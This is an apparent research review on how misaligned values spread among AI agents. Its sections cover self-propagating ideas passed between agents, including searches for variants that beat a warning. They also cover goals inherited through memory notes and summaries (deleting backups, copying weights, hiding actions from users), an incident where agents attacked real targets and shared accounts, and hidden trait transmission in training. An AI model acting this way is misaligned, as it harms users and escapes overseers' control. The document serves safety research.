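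A version can become common through luck when there are only 20 meetings per hop, so the researchers retested each distinct version from the last hop in 50 new meetings. For both the advertising idea and the installation idea, some altered versions spread better than the original. The hosts made the changes, and versions that converted more agents had more hosts in the next hop, without anyone choosing them for their success.

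This is good evidence that selection can improve an idea's spread without a designer, although the size of the effect is uncertain. If the true success rate is near one half, a test of 50 meetings has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The best of several versions would then often beat the original by a few points even if all the versions spread equally well. Retesting the winners would show how much of their advantage was real.

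A version that spreads better is not necessarily more harmful. An idea could gain converts by dropping the parts that agents object to, as the fading ideologies did. The 50-meeting test measured how well the versions spread. To judge harm, researchers would also have to compare what the agents carrying each version did.

### Tasks, distrust and warnings

Most deployed agents have work to do, and the ideas spread less when the researchers gave agents coding tasks, mainly because the work distracted hosts. For example, one host decided to keep its file advertising the cryptocurrency, but then noticed an unfinished book-tracking app and asked the other agent about the next task instead of passing on the idea. It remained a host and might have tried to spread the idea in a session with less work. Developers who monitor only messages between agents would miss hosts like this.

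Agents with an empty SOUL.md were more susceptible than those with the default, but a more detailed character did not guarantee safety. One agent with a pirate personality accepted the installation idea, ran the script and reported success in pirate language.

Distrust had a clearer effect. In one condition, the opening prompt told agents they had signed up to a network for meeting other agents. The conversations were otherwise the same, but the ideas spread substantially less. One agent offered to look into the recommended software on its own but refused to adopt rules from an agent it had just met.

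The strongest protection was a short warning in SOUL.md about self-propagating ideas. The researchers used the first version they generated, without trying to improve it, and in the main tests it stopped the action ideas completely. They then ran a new search, with Haiku agents, for variants that could get past it. The model writing the variants had access to the failed conversations, which revealed the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 variants, none had spread beyond one hop, and the rare exceptions that spread at all made that hop about 5% of the time.

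The researchers think the warning worked because these ideas needed explicit instructions to keep spreading, and warned agents looked for such instructions. Without them, hosts soon stopped passing the idea on. The researchers accept that a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training, might get past the warning. Their explanation also doesn't cover every self-propagating value. In the study by Das and colleagues, the agent that wanted its team's wiki deleted left a note for its successor without asking it to recruit anyone, so a warning about chain messages might not have helped.

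General scepticism could make agents reject more good information than a warning would. In the experiments by Banerjee and Moghaddas, agents with a highly sceptical persona never accepted the temperature forecast, however plausible it was and however many peers endorsed it. The warning was narrower because it concerned requests to do something and pass it on. Researchers could next test how often warned agents reject good advice that they ought to share, such as news of a software bug.

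Because warned agents often "cured" the hosts they met, developers may need to warn far fewer agents. Suppose a host meets one agent a day and converts an unwarned agent half the time, and developers reset hosts after four days on average. If warned agents only refuse, the idea dies out once half the population has the warning. Now suppose that a warned agent also cures half the hosts it meets. With v as the warned share, the idea grows only if

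0.5(1 − v) > 0.25 + 0.5v

The left side is the rate at which a host converts other agents, and the right side is the rate at which resets and cures remove hosts. The two sides are equal when v is 0.25, so warning a quarter of the agents is enough. The cure rate is an assumption, since the experiments showed that cures were frequent but not how frequent they would be in a mixed population.

The researchers expect that once an idea is widespread, developers would have to reset most of the hosts at about the same time, or the remaining hosts could convert the reset ones again. Including the warning in the default file would also help here, because each reset would produce an agent that was hard to convert.

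### Where the mystical themes came from

The engineered ideas tended to mention resonance, consciousness, protocols or networks of nodes. Similar themes appear in some conversations between two copies of a model. Selection may have favoured these themes because they help ideas spread, or Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote the variants, may just tend to write this way.

To find out, the researchers asked Kimi for new texts on the same ideas without putting them through any selection. They used both the original instructions and a version without wording that might suggest the themes, such as references to souls and wiped memories. Another model then checked which themes appeared in each text:

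| Theme | New texts, neutral instructions | New texts, original instructions | Texts after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction nodes | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

If selection had produced the themes, they should have been much more common in the last column than in the middle one. Most appeared at similar rates in both, and convergence became rarer. The themes therefore came largely from the model that wrote the texts, and its instructions account for much of the emphasis on consciousness. Four of the five other models tested also used the themes often when asked to write such ideas. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with consciousness in only 1% of its texts.

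The themes may still help an idea spread, but they are not necessary. Removing them reduced the spread of the harmful ideologies in particular, although rewriting a text while keeping some of the themes also tended to weaken it. Action ideas generally did about as well without the themes, and a new search that banned the themes still found ideologies that spread.

In another experiment, the researchers compared the internal activity of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, on texts with the themes and on plainer versions of the same texts. This gave them a pattern associated with the style, which they then strengthened in agents that had a harmless passion and a tool for sending messages. When asked what it wanted to do, a Gemma agent that loved books normally planned a file of reading suggestions, but with the pattern strengthened, it messaged another agent to recommend a novel.

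Both models contacted other agents substantially more often when the pattern was strengthened, so they seem to associate this style with sharing. But the themed texts may also have contained stronger requests to spread the idea, and the pattern could reflect that difference instead. Either way, the style would be an unreliable warning sign, because a monitor trained to detect talk of resonance and nodes would catch much of what Kimi wrote but could miss an idea that agents expressed in ordinary office language.

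### Failure on a simulated social network

Two agents with nothing to do but talk to each other for ten turns each are easy to influence. For a harder test, the researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and let six agents fill it with posts and comments. A new agent then browsed the site, where the latest post contained the engineered idea. If the agent saved the idea to its files, the researchers wiped its context, moved the site's clock forward by two hours and let the agent post. They then used that post to test the next agent.

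The researchers searched extensively for posts that would spread in this way, using Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They found some that converted the first agent but none that converted a second, even when the agents had an empty SOUL.md and the idea was a harmless greeting. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts distracted them. Hosts also mixed the idea with the philosophical posts they had been reading. In one case, a simple custom of welcoming newcomers turned into an essay on how consciousness moves through time and lost almost all of its practical instructions.

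The researchers had some success only when they stopped relying on agents to copy the idea. They changed the installation script so that running it replaced the agent's SOUL.md directly, as ordinary malicious software might. In a single-hop test, this version passed from one Gemini 3 Flash agent to another about 60% of the time, but only about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4 and never with Haiku. Since the script did the copying, the result is weak evidence about persuasion, but it shows that a decision about software can change an agent's values.

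Spreading an idea was easier on the simulated site than on the real one in some ways and harder in others. The simulated site had few users and a narrow range of subjects, and agents returning to it sometimes recognised the same names, which may have made posting again seem pointless. The researchers still expect spreading an idea to be harder on the real site.

Results from the other two settings probably overestimate the danger in most current systems. The agents started with little history, and those in the chain could also rewrite part of their own system prompt, which many real agents cannot do. The researchers mostly used Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, partly because these models were relatively susceptible. But they searched only for ideas that a language model could write under fairly simple instructions, and they gave the agents only short sessions. A more determined attacker, or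 months of ordinary use, might produce more contagious ideas.

An attacker may also have little need for a contagious idea at present. When a team of coding agents shares one computer, controlling a single agent is usually enough to reach the machine, and on a social network it is easier to post the same message thousands of times than to write one that spreads itself. Self-propagation becomes more useful when companies divide work among many specialised agents and an attacker must go through several of them to reach the only one with access to something valuable.

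None of these experiments put two self-propagating values into the same population. The engineered ideas competed with assigned tasks, the default SOUL.md and whatever the models had learned in training, and the outcome depended greatly on the model.

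## Experiments on goals inherited through memory

A note in an agent's memory file can affect every later session. For example, a coding agent might record that a test server is slow on Mondays, and next week's agent can plan around it. The session that wrote the note has ended by then, so the later agent can't ask what the note meant or why it was written.

A stored note avoids the losses that occur in retelling, and it can reach hundreds of later sessions without any effort to spread it. But if the memory belongs to a single agent that runs one session at a time, each session holding the note leads to at most one more, so the fitness of the value it carries can't exceed one. The value can gain hosts only if several agents read the same memory or someone copies it.

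Mallen's warning about misaligned values was mainly about notes of this kind. Redwood Research thinks the spread of ambitious goals during use is the most plausible way for current AIs to become consistently hostile, but still considers it quite unlikely.

### A goal the first agent can't carry out

Das and colleagues tested whether a goal can pass from one session to the next through notes alone. As in the case of the deleted wiki, a system prompt makes the first agent misaligned, but that agent lacks a tool or permission it needs to act. A second, ordinary agent can act, and it inherits only the first agent's notes.

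The researchers built 20 scenarios in 17 simulated environments. In one, an email agent rewrites a message that its user dictated word for word, supposedly to protect the user. In others, an agent deletes a company's only off-site backup or reports that a working drug failed.

They gave the first agent one of two kinds of prompt. One kind stated the goal, such as preventing the agent's own replacement, and sometimes suggested that later sessions would have to carry it out. The other described only what the agent valued, for example that its continued operation was essential to its users. For each model and scenario, an automated search looked for the most effective prompt of each kind, and the researchers then ran the whole test eight times with that prompt. The table shows how often the second agent carried out the goal after the first had recorded it:

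| First agent's prompt | All runs | Harmful goals | Undesirable goals | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the goal | 58% | 48% | 68% | Claude Opus 5 (21%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (85%) |
| Describes only values | 18% | 14% | 22% | Mistral Medium (4%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (62%) |
| Neutral (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% for every model |

These figures cover ten models. Das and colleagues left out an eleventh, Claude Fable 5, because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios. It also passed a goal on in at least one of the remaining five.

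In the control, the first agent could still write anything to memory, and the second had the same task and tools, so the difference in results came from the misaligned prompt. In the scenario at a bank's fraud desk, Gemini 3.1 Pro froze an innocent customer's account in none of the eight control runs, but in seven of eight runs with each of the two misaligned prompts.

The 58% figure reflects the second agent's behavior more than the first's. It isn't surprising that an agent records a goal when its instructions describe the goal in detail and may suggest saving it. For most models, the success rate was close to the rate when the researchers planted a suitable note themselves. The important finding is that ordinary agents often acted on such notes.

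The 18% figure is better evidence about the first agent, which had to work out both what to do and how to get a later agent to do it. However, some of the prompts about values were close to instructions. One described a coding agent that was slow to accept that anything was impossible and kept notes on what its environment allowed, because similar environments would recur. An agent with that description doesn't need much ingenuity to leave a useful note. Das and colleagues had another model reject prompts that told the agent to pursue the goal or save it, but the search could still favour prompts that hinted at both.

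The differences between models are also hard to interpret because the researchers searched for prompts separately for each model. A low rate could mean that the model is cautious or that the search missed a prompt that would have worked.

### Why harmful goals spread less

The researchers called a goal "harmful" if it was clearly bad without much context, such as copying an AI's weights to an outside machine, and "undesirable" if it was wrong only because of the circumstances. The two groups overlap in severity. Reporting an innocent bank customer for fraud scored 8 out of 10 on their harm scale, as high as deleting the only off-site backup, but they classed the report as undesirable because fraud desks often have good reason to freeze accounts.

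The gap between 48% and 68% may therefore depend partly on how easily an agent can recognise the harm. If so, agents would be least likely to resist harmful actions that resemble their normal work. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the damage the same and varying how obvious it is.

### A hundred sessions later

In practice, an opportunity to act might not come in the next session. Das and colleagues therefore inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents for ten combinations of model and scenario. The agents in these sessions could add notes but not delete any. After every ten sessions, the researchers tested eight times whether a new agent would still carry out the original goal.

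Memory grew substantially in eight of the ten cases, and in five of those the goal remained almost as effective after 100 sessions as at the start. For example, Kimi K3 still nearly always rewrote the user's email when the memory contained about 58 kilobytes (very roughly ten thousand words) of other notes.

The three goals that lost their effect had the highest harm ratings in this experiment. Agents in later sessions rejected two of them. Gemini's goal of copying its weights lost its effect after an agent in the eleventh session labelled the note malicious. Claude Haiku 4.5's goal was to decrypt a set of clients' keys, and the next agent checked the instruction against its environment and flagged it as inconsistent or planted. No agent explicitly rejected GPT-5 Mini's goal of deleting a backup, but agents acted on it less often as other notes accumulated.

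Five of the eight notes still had influence after 100 sessions. If every session had the same chance of ending a note's influence, that chance would be about 0.5%. A note would then have only about a 5% chance of failing within the first 11 sessions, but agents rejected two of the eight in that time. It seems more likely that some notes arouse suspicion almost immediately and others hardly ever do. Each of the three failures involved a different model, so it is uncertain whether this depends on the harm.

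Results could differ for agents that regularly delete or merge old notes. Such an agent might delete a dangerous note by chance. It might also merge that note with others and drop the details that would have made a later agent suspicious.

### Passing a goal to a different model

Developers often replace a model but keep its memory files. Das and colleagues tested this by having one model write the note and another inherit it. In 12 combinations of models and scenario, the second model carried out the goal more often when the other model had written the note than when it had written the note itself. GPT-5.6 Sol destroyed a colleague's code branch in two of eight runs when it inherited its own note, and in all eight when the note came from Gemini 3.6 Flash.

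In most of these combinations, the second model nearly always acted on notes the researchers had planted, so its low rate when tested alone came mainly from seldom writing such notes. Suppose a model writes down a misaligned goal one time in eight but acts on every such note it finds. Tested alone, it carries out the goal in 12.5% of runs. If it inherits the memory of a model that writes the goal down five times in eight, the rate rises to 62.5%, although the model itself hasn't changed.

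Some of the 12 increases may be due to chance, since each test had only eight runs and the researchers selected these results because they were increases. A change from two runs to eight is hard to explain by chance, but the change from one run to five in another combination could be luck. In half of the pairs they tested, the goal was at least as effective after the change of model as before, so a new model can't be relied on to discard a goal its predecessor left.

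Screening notes or removing the memory tool reduced the spread of goals but did not stop it. Das and colleagues suggest checking whether each action makes sense for the agent's current task, and training agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to reconsider. An agent whose task is to save some code changes has no obvious reason to delete the team's wiki, so the check should catch the deletion. But useful notes can also call for actions outside the task, such as clearing temporary files before saving.

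### Does the second agent adopt the goal?

Das and colleagues examined whether the second agent acted strategically. An agent that cared about the goal would presumably wait for a chance to achieve it. The second agents attempted the action in 72% of runs with an opportunity and in 32% of runs where it was absent or not obvious. For harmful goals, the figures were 69% and 47%. Many agents therefore seem to have followed the note without considering whether the action could succeed.

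When the first agent's prompt had stated the goal, the second agent did not reveal the action to the user in 53% of successful runs. Das and colleagues call this concealment, but an agent that reported only on its assigned task would also count. The rate depended much more on the scenario than on the model.

A stronger test would put the second agent in a new situation where the same value called for a different action. For example, researchers could ask the agent that inherited the note about the wiki to choose documentation for a new project, and see whether it avoided wikis in general. If it didn't, the note had passed on an instruction but not a value.

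### Continuing misconduct that is already under way

In another kind of test, called a misalignment continuation evaluation, researchers write the record of a session themselves instead of having a first agent produce it. The record shows an AI that has already started to misbehave, and the model being tested is placed partway through, as if the earlier actions were its own. It can continue the misconduct, correct it or ignore it. These tests matter because a model might carry on with sabotage already under way even if it would never start any itself.

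In the simplest version, researchers generate an artificial record, cut it off just after the misconduct becomes visible, and ask the model for a single next action. They check whether the model continues the misconduct and whether it reports what has already happened.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, developed a longer version about research sabotage. The model works in a realistic simulated research codebase, with a record of earlier steps that undermined the research. The researchers also compare the model's private reasoning with what it tells the user, and look for signs that it has recognised that it is being tested. Das and colleagues cite this work as an example of models continuing sabotage that they would not start.

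Wu and colleagues found a large effect in a similar experiment, but they told the agents to continue the unsafe work. An agent that finds the same work but isn't told to continue it might be more willing to stop.

A record of the model's own supposed actions puts more pressure on it than a note does, because stopping means breaking with what it has apparently been doing. The model may also be playing along with a role, in which case the experiment would overstate its willingness to misbehave in real work. On the other hand, models can sometimes tell that someone else wrote their history, and a model that notices may behave better than usual. Researchers could estimate the effect of the pressure to continue by including records of odd but harmless behaviour, such as naming every file after a river. If models continued that behaviour as readily as misbehaviour, much of the result would reflect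 a general tendency to continue patterns.

Researchers working with AISI have since started a broader evaluation, announced in September 2026. It is meant to cover several routes by which misconduct can spread. Early results suggest that frontier models sometimes continue misconduct that is already under way. Other possible routes include memory files, shared code, messages between agents, web pages, and the summaries that agents write during long sessions.

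### A doubt lost in a summary

A single agent can also inherit mistakes from itself. When its context fills up, a model summarises the work so far and the agent continues from the summary, which is called compaction. The agent then depends on the summary much as a new agent depends on its predecessor's notes.

This contributed to an incident at AISI in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer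 caught the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), AISI's technical report notes that compaction could remove important doubts. An agent might suspect that its target was a real person, but a few steps later treat it as certain that the target was part of the simulation. Hedges also disappeared quickly in Ghafouri and Ferrara's retelling experiment, but the doubt this agent lost was a reason to stop.

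Das and colleagues say that misaligned goals persisted through summaries in the incident. AISI attributes the agent's actions mainly to persistence in its assigned task, which a misconfigured prompt made harder in some runs. An agent can do serious harm while pursuing an assigned goal if it wrongly believes that everyone it attacks is fictional. The summary then passes on a false belief, and correcting that belief may be enough to stop the harm.

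The false belief doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior. Pignati reports that the agent at one point judged that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real, and continued anyway. AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that its actions had real effects.

Agents in separate runs also inherited from one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Another wrote rules for sharing these resources, including a rule to post solutions for future agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board in a similar way. Because the agents at AISI were already working on the same challenge, they passed on tools and working habits.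 There is no sign that any of them converted another to a new goal.

Faulty summaries are also common in ordinary work. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested how well agents continue long tasks after compaction. Of the runs that failed early, 92.5% had inherited at least one error from the summary, as had 85.8% of the runs that used up their budget. In almost half of the failed runs, the summary had left out something critical. These percentages don't show that the errors caused the failures, because successful runs may contain errors too. But they make it plausible that a summary could omit a warning or restriction without anyone intending it.

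### From inheritance to real-world risk

Making the first agent misaligned on purpose lets researchers study inheritance without waiting for a rare event, but it doesn't show how often agents become misaligned on their own. Suppose ten agents each acquire a misaligned goal they can't yet carry out, and each later session has a 1% chance of providing the missing permission. Each agent then has a 63% chance of getting that permission within its next 100 sessions. If 18% of the goals would survive and lead to action given an opportunity, the expected number of harmful acts across the ten agents is about one.

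Only the 18% in this calculation comes from an experiment. If misaligned goals arose a hundred times as often, the result would be over a hundred acts. Persistence also matters in this calculation, because a note that lasted only one session would have a 1% chance of coinciding with an opportunity instead of 63%.

Some models write troubling notes even without a misaligned prompt. Das and colleagues cite OpenAI reports of models that put unauthorised instructions into their own summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. Logs from ordinary use could show how often this happens and whether models follow the instructions in later sessions.

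The experiment also doesn't show whether an inherited goal would spread at the expense of competing goals. The notes that accumulated over 100 sessions concerned unrelated work, so none of them contained a competing value. A direct test would give a team one shared memory with two conflicting notes, such as an instruction to delete old records and an instruction to preserve them. Researchers could count how often agents followed each note and how often they copied it into other files. If agents mostly followed the note that matched their training, the developers' values would have an advantage that a test with a single note can't reveal.

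Das and colleagues also used a system prompt to create the misalignment, and that prompt is gone when the second session begins. A model that had become misaligned in training would have the same tendency in both sessions. Its successor might then need only a short reminder, or no note at all.

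## Experiments on training and hidden signals

When developers train one model (the student) on text from another (the teacher), they can first check the text for unwanted traits. For example, they can remove flattering answers. But a student can also pick up some traits from text that shows no sign of them, an effect known as subliminal learning.

### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They gave a teacher a system prompt saying that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. They then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and separators. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these answers without showing it the prompt about cats. Some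 students trained this way pick cats when asked for their favourite animal, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how this could happen. Both weights start at zero. The model's tendency to write a certain number is u + v, and its preference for cats is v. Suppose prompting the teacher about cats has the same effect as raising its v to 1. The teacher's tendency to write the number then rises to 1, and the student is trained to match it. Training adjusts the student's u and v equally, because both affect the number equally, and stops when each is 0.5. The student now writes the number as often as the teacher does, and has acquired half of the teacher's preference for cats.

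This works only because both models use v for numbers and for cats. A student with a different design might use separate weights for the two, in which case the same training would not affect its liking for cats.

A similar argument applies to large models that start from the same weights, as long as the teacher has changed only slightly. Let d be the list of differences between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be a table showing how much each weight affects each output in the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A small training step that reduces this gap changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and d is

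dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the training text is about. If the two models start from different weights, there is no such guarantee.

The calculation doesn't show how much of any particular trait will pass to the student. It is also only a rough guide to the cat experiments, where the teacher differs from the student in its prompt, not its weights.

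### When the effect disappears

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in a small Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Google's Gemma 3. They also showed that it vanished when training skipped the places where the teacher and student would have predicted different tokens. Nief and colleagues produced the effect in Qwen for several more animals, including eagles and wolves, but not for dolphins. They did not find it in Llama 3.1.

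The result depends heavily on the training method. These experiments on open models used LoRA, a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on its rank. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank 8 add-on has 16,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a million in the full table. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 1% at rank 2, 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

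The two-weight model suggests why a large add-on might weaken the effect. If the student had 99 weights that affected only numbers, training would spread the change over all those weights and v, and the liking for cats would rise by 0.01. At very low ranks, the student may not be able to learn the teacher's number habits.

The effect also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained wolf students with one of three prompts and tested each student with all three. The table shows how often the rank 8 students mentioned wolves:

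| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 21% | 13% | 19% |
| No prompt | 2% | 20% | 18% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1% | 13% | 98% |

A student model trained under the name "ChatGPT" mentioned wolves very often when it was called by that name, but almost never when it was called Qwen. The researchers also removed most of the effect by switching off the add-on only where the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt. Most of these students did not acquire a value in the sense of a lasting tendency across situations.

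Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA and too unstable to transmit traits reliably. This is well supported for the small open models they tested, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on GPT models remain unexplained. The need for a matching prompt may also offer little protection, because a company can easily use the same standard prompt in training and in its product. Developers who worry about hidden traits could test a student under several prompts, including the one they trained it with.

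### A hidden preference in ordinary messages

A related effect needs no training. A prompt about loving a certain number can make a model favour a certain animal, and Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used this effect in *Thought Virus*. For the small Qwen model in their main experiment, 613 was linked to lions. They found such links by testing all 1,000 three-digit numbers and keeping the ten most strongly linked to each animal.

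They then placed six agents in a chain. They used the first agent's system prompt to give it a love of the number, and the opening message to tell it to spread that love. The other five agents had ordinary assistant prompts. Each agent wrote to the next, and afterwards the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times. They left out conversations that mentioned the target animal, which were under 1% of the total.

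Talking about any number can change how often a model names an animal, so they repeated the experiment with ten random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents named the animal after a conversation about a linked number than after one about a random number, averaged over the ten linked numbers:

| Position in the chain | Lion | Panda | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.2 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
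| Second | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Third | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The preference weakened along the chain but often persisted. For the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for three of the ten animals. Letting replies travel back up the chain made no significant difference. Weckbecker and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues had found no subliminal learning.

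Some of the increases look large because the normal rate was very low. With the most effective number, the first agent named lions 1,386 times as often as an agent that had no system prompt and had taken part in no conversation. The first agent's rate can't exceed 100%, so the normal rate was at most 0.07%. The sixth agent named lions 9.4 times as often as normal, but still in less than 0.7% of its answers.

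The researchers also tested truthfulness, using a chain of three agents and 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They compared the ten numbers that had most reduced the first agent's accuracy with the ten that had most increased it:

| Agent | Accuracy with "deceitful" numbers | Accuracy with "truthful" numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| Second | 73.2% | 73.8% |
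| Third | 73.8% | 74.2% |

The differences are statistically significant, but for the third agent the gap is only about three questions out of 684. With a neutral prompt and no conversation, the model scored 78.7%. Chatting about either kind of number therefore lowered the third agent's score by more than four points, about ten times as much as the choice of number did. An openly misaligned system prompt lowered the score to 63.4%.

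The agents praised the number 613 openly, and only its link to lions was hidden. A monitor that noticed several agents praising 613 for no reason could have stopped the chain. The link was already in each agent's weights, and the messages only activated it. Weckbecker and colleagues expect such links to differ between models, so an agent running on another model could pass on the number without coming to prefer lions. The first agent was also instructed to spread the number, so the experiment doesn't show that a preference for lions leads an agent to spread that preference.

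### Breeding a model's answers

In a training loop, a model writes several answers, someone or something selects the best, and the model trains on the selection. Plant and animal breeders have long had a formula for processes of this kind, called the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. R is the change in the next generation's average, and h², the heritability, is the fraction of S that offspring inherit. Suppose the sheep in a flock give an average of 4 kg of wool each, and a farmer breeds only from sheep that average 5 kg. If h² is 0.3, the next generation will average 4.3 kg.

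*Value Dynamics*, a five-week project for a BlueDot course, applied this idea to two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned them to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt and a judge kept two of them. The model then trained on the kept answers, and the researcher measured the value again with new prompts.

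Two quantities determined most of what happened. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers, or how much they differ. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. It ranges from −1, when the judge consistently prefers answers with less of the value, to 1, when it consistently prefers answers with more. The forecast for S is

S ≈ spread × agreement

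For example, suppose three of a model's six answers choose the risky gamble and three choose the safe one. Scoring risky answers as 1 and safe ones as 0 gives an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. If agreement is 0.4, S is 0.2, so about 70% of the kept answers should be risky when averaged over many prompts. The model trains directly on these answers. Under the project's simplest rule, its new value will equal their average, which amounts to a heritability of 1, so the model would choose the risky gamble 70% of the time in the next round.

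At 70%, the spread falls to √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46. If agreement stays at 0.4, the value rises by another 0.18 to 0.88, where the spread is only 0.32. Selection therefore has less effect as the answers become more alike. If all six answers are risky, even a judge that strongly prefers safe answers can't lower the value, because it has no safe answer to choose.

Breeders normally include another factor for how strict the selection is. If scores follow a bell curve and a judge keeps the best two of six answers, this factor is about 0.95, so leaving it out changes little. If the judge kept only the best of a hundred answers, the factor would be about 2.5 and the value could move much faster.

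### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 340 single rounds, predicting that the next value would equal the average of the kept answers gave a mean error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. The improvement is modest, and the prediction requires knowing which answers the judge kept. The product of spread and agreement can be calculated without that knowledge, and it accounted for about 80% of the variation in S.

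The forecasts for whole runs are more impressive. Forecasts of a run's final value based only on first-round measurements had a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. That baseline is easy to beat when most runs change a lot, but the forecasts also lost little accuracy further ahead, with the error rising only from 0.100 at one round to 0.130 at four. When the researcher added realistic random noise, 89% of the final values fell within a range meant to contain 80%, so the ranges were slightly too wide.

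The researcher also intervened in two runs. In one, the judge was the original model without the fine-tuning, and the preference for risk had climbed close to its maximum. Replacing this judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer reversed the climb. In the other, the value had stopped changing because the answers had become too similar, and adding answers from the original model allowed the judge to shift it again. Each intervention is a single experiment, but both outcomes match the formula's predictions.

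The project covered only short loops and two values. For insecure code, it measured how the model described its own coding habits, not the code it wrote. Agreement also drifted during training, because the judge was choosing from a changing set of answers. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seed, this drift raised some values and lowered others, which can't be forecast from the first round.

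### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Reinforcement learning works in a similar way, except that it makes highly rewarded answers more likely instead of keeping some and discarding the rest. It can also spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation for this kind of training. If s is the amount of a trait in an answer and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, then

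change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Traits visible in the answer itself have no copying term, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

They tested the equation on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A very small Qwen model answered multiple-choice arithmetic problems, and each prompt included a hint about the answer. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. Depending on the run, between 10% and 90% of the hints were correct.

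Suppose 75% of the hints are correct and the model follows the hint in 40 of 100 answers, so that 30 of those are right. Of its other 60 answers, 15 are right. An update then makes each right answer 11% more likely and each wrong one 9% less likely. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 40% to 0.30 × 1.11 + 0.10 × 0.91, or 42.4%. The reward depends only on whether an answer is right, but following the hint becomes more common because answers that follow it are right more often.

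After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely tracked the change. Soubki and colleagues also ran a simplified simulation, in which traits that tended to go with low rewards became rarer and a trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

*Value Dynamics* made its forecasts for small models, but the same approach appears to work in a larger training programme. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a formula in which each training batch changes a behaviour in proportion to the behaviour's frequency times its average reward advantage. Reward itself is expected to improve at a rate proportional to the remaining spread in reward among answers to the same prompt. With a single constant fitted on one run, predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with actual gains across 318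 runs. Changes to the reward function also accurately predicted declines in misbehaviour. Developers could therefore estimate before a run which unwanted behaviours it is likely to strengthen, provided those behaviours already appear often enough to measure.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that earn reward across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not the developers intended it.

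A calculation with invented numbers shows why variety in training environments might matter. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of any strategy that earned reward by 1.1, and there are 100 updates. If all of them come from one environment, a trick that works only there gains as much as reward-seeking does, so whichever was more common at first stays ahead. If the updates come equally from ten environments, the odds of each local trick grow 2.6-fold over its ten updates, while the odds of reward-seeking grow nearly 14,000-fold over all 100. Even if reward-seeking started out 1,000 times rarer than the local tricks, it would end up about five times more common.

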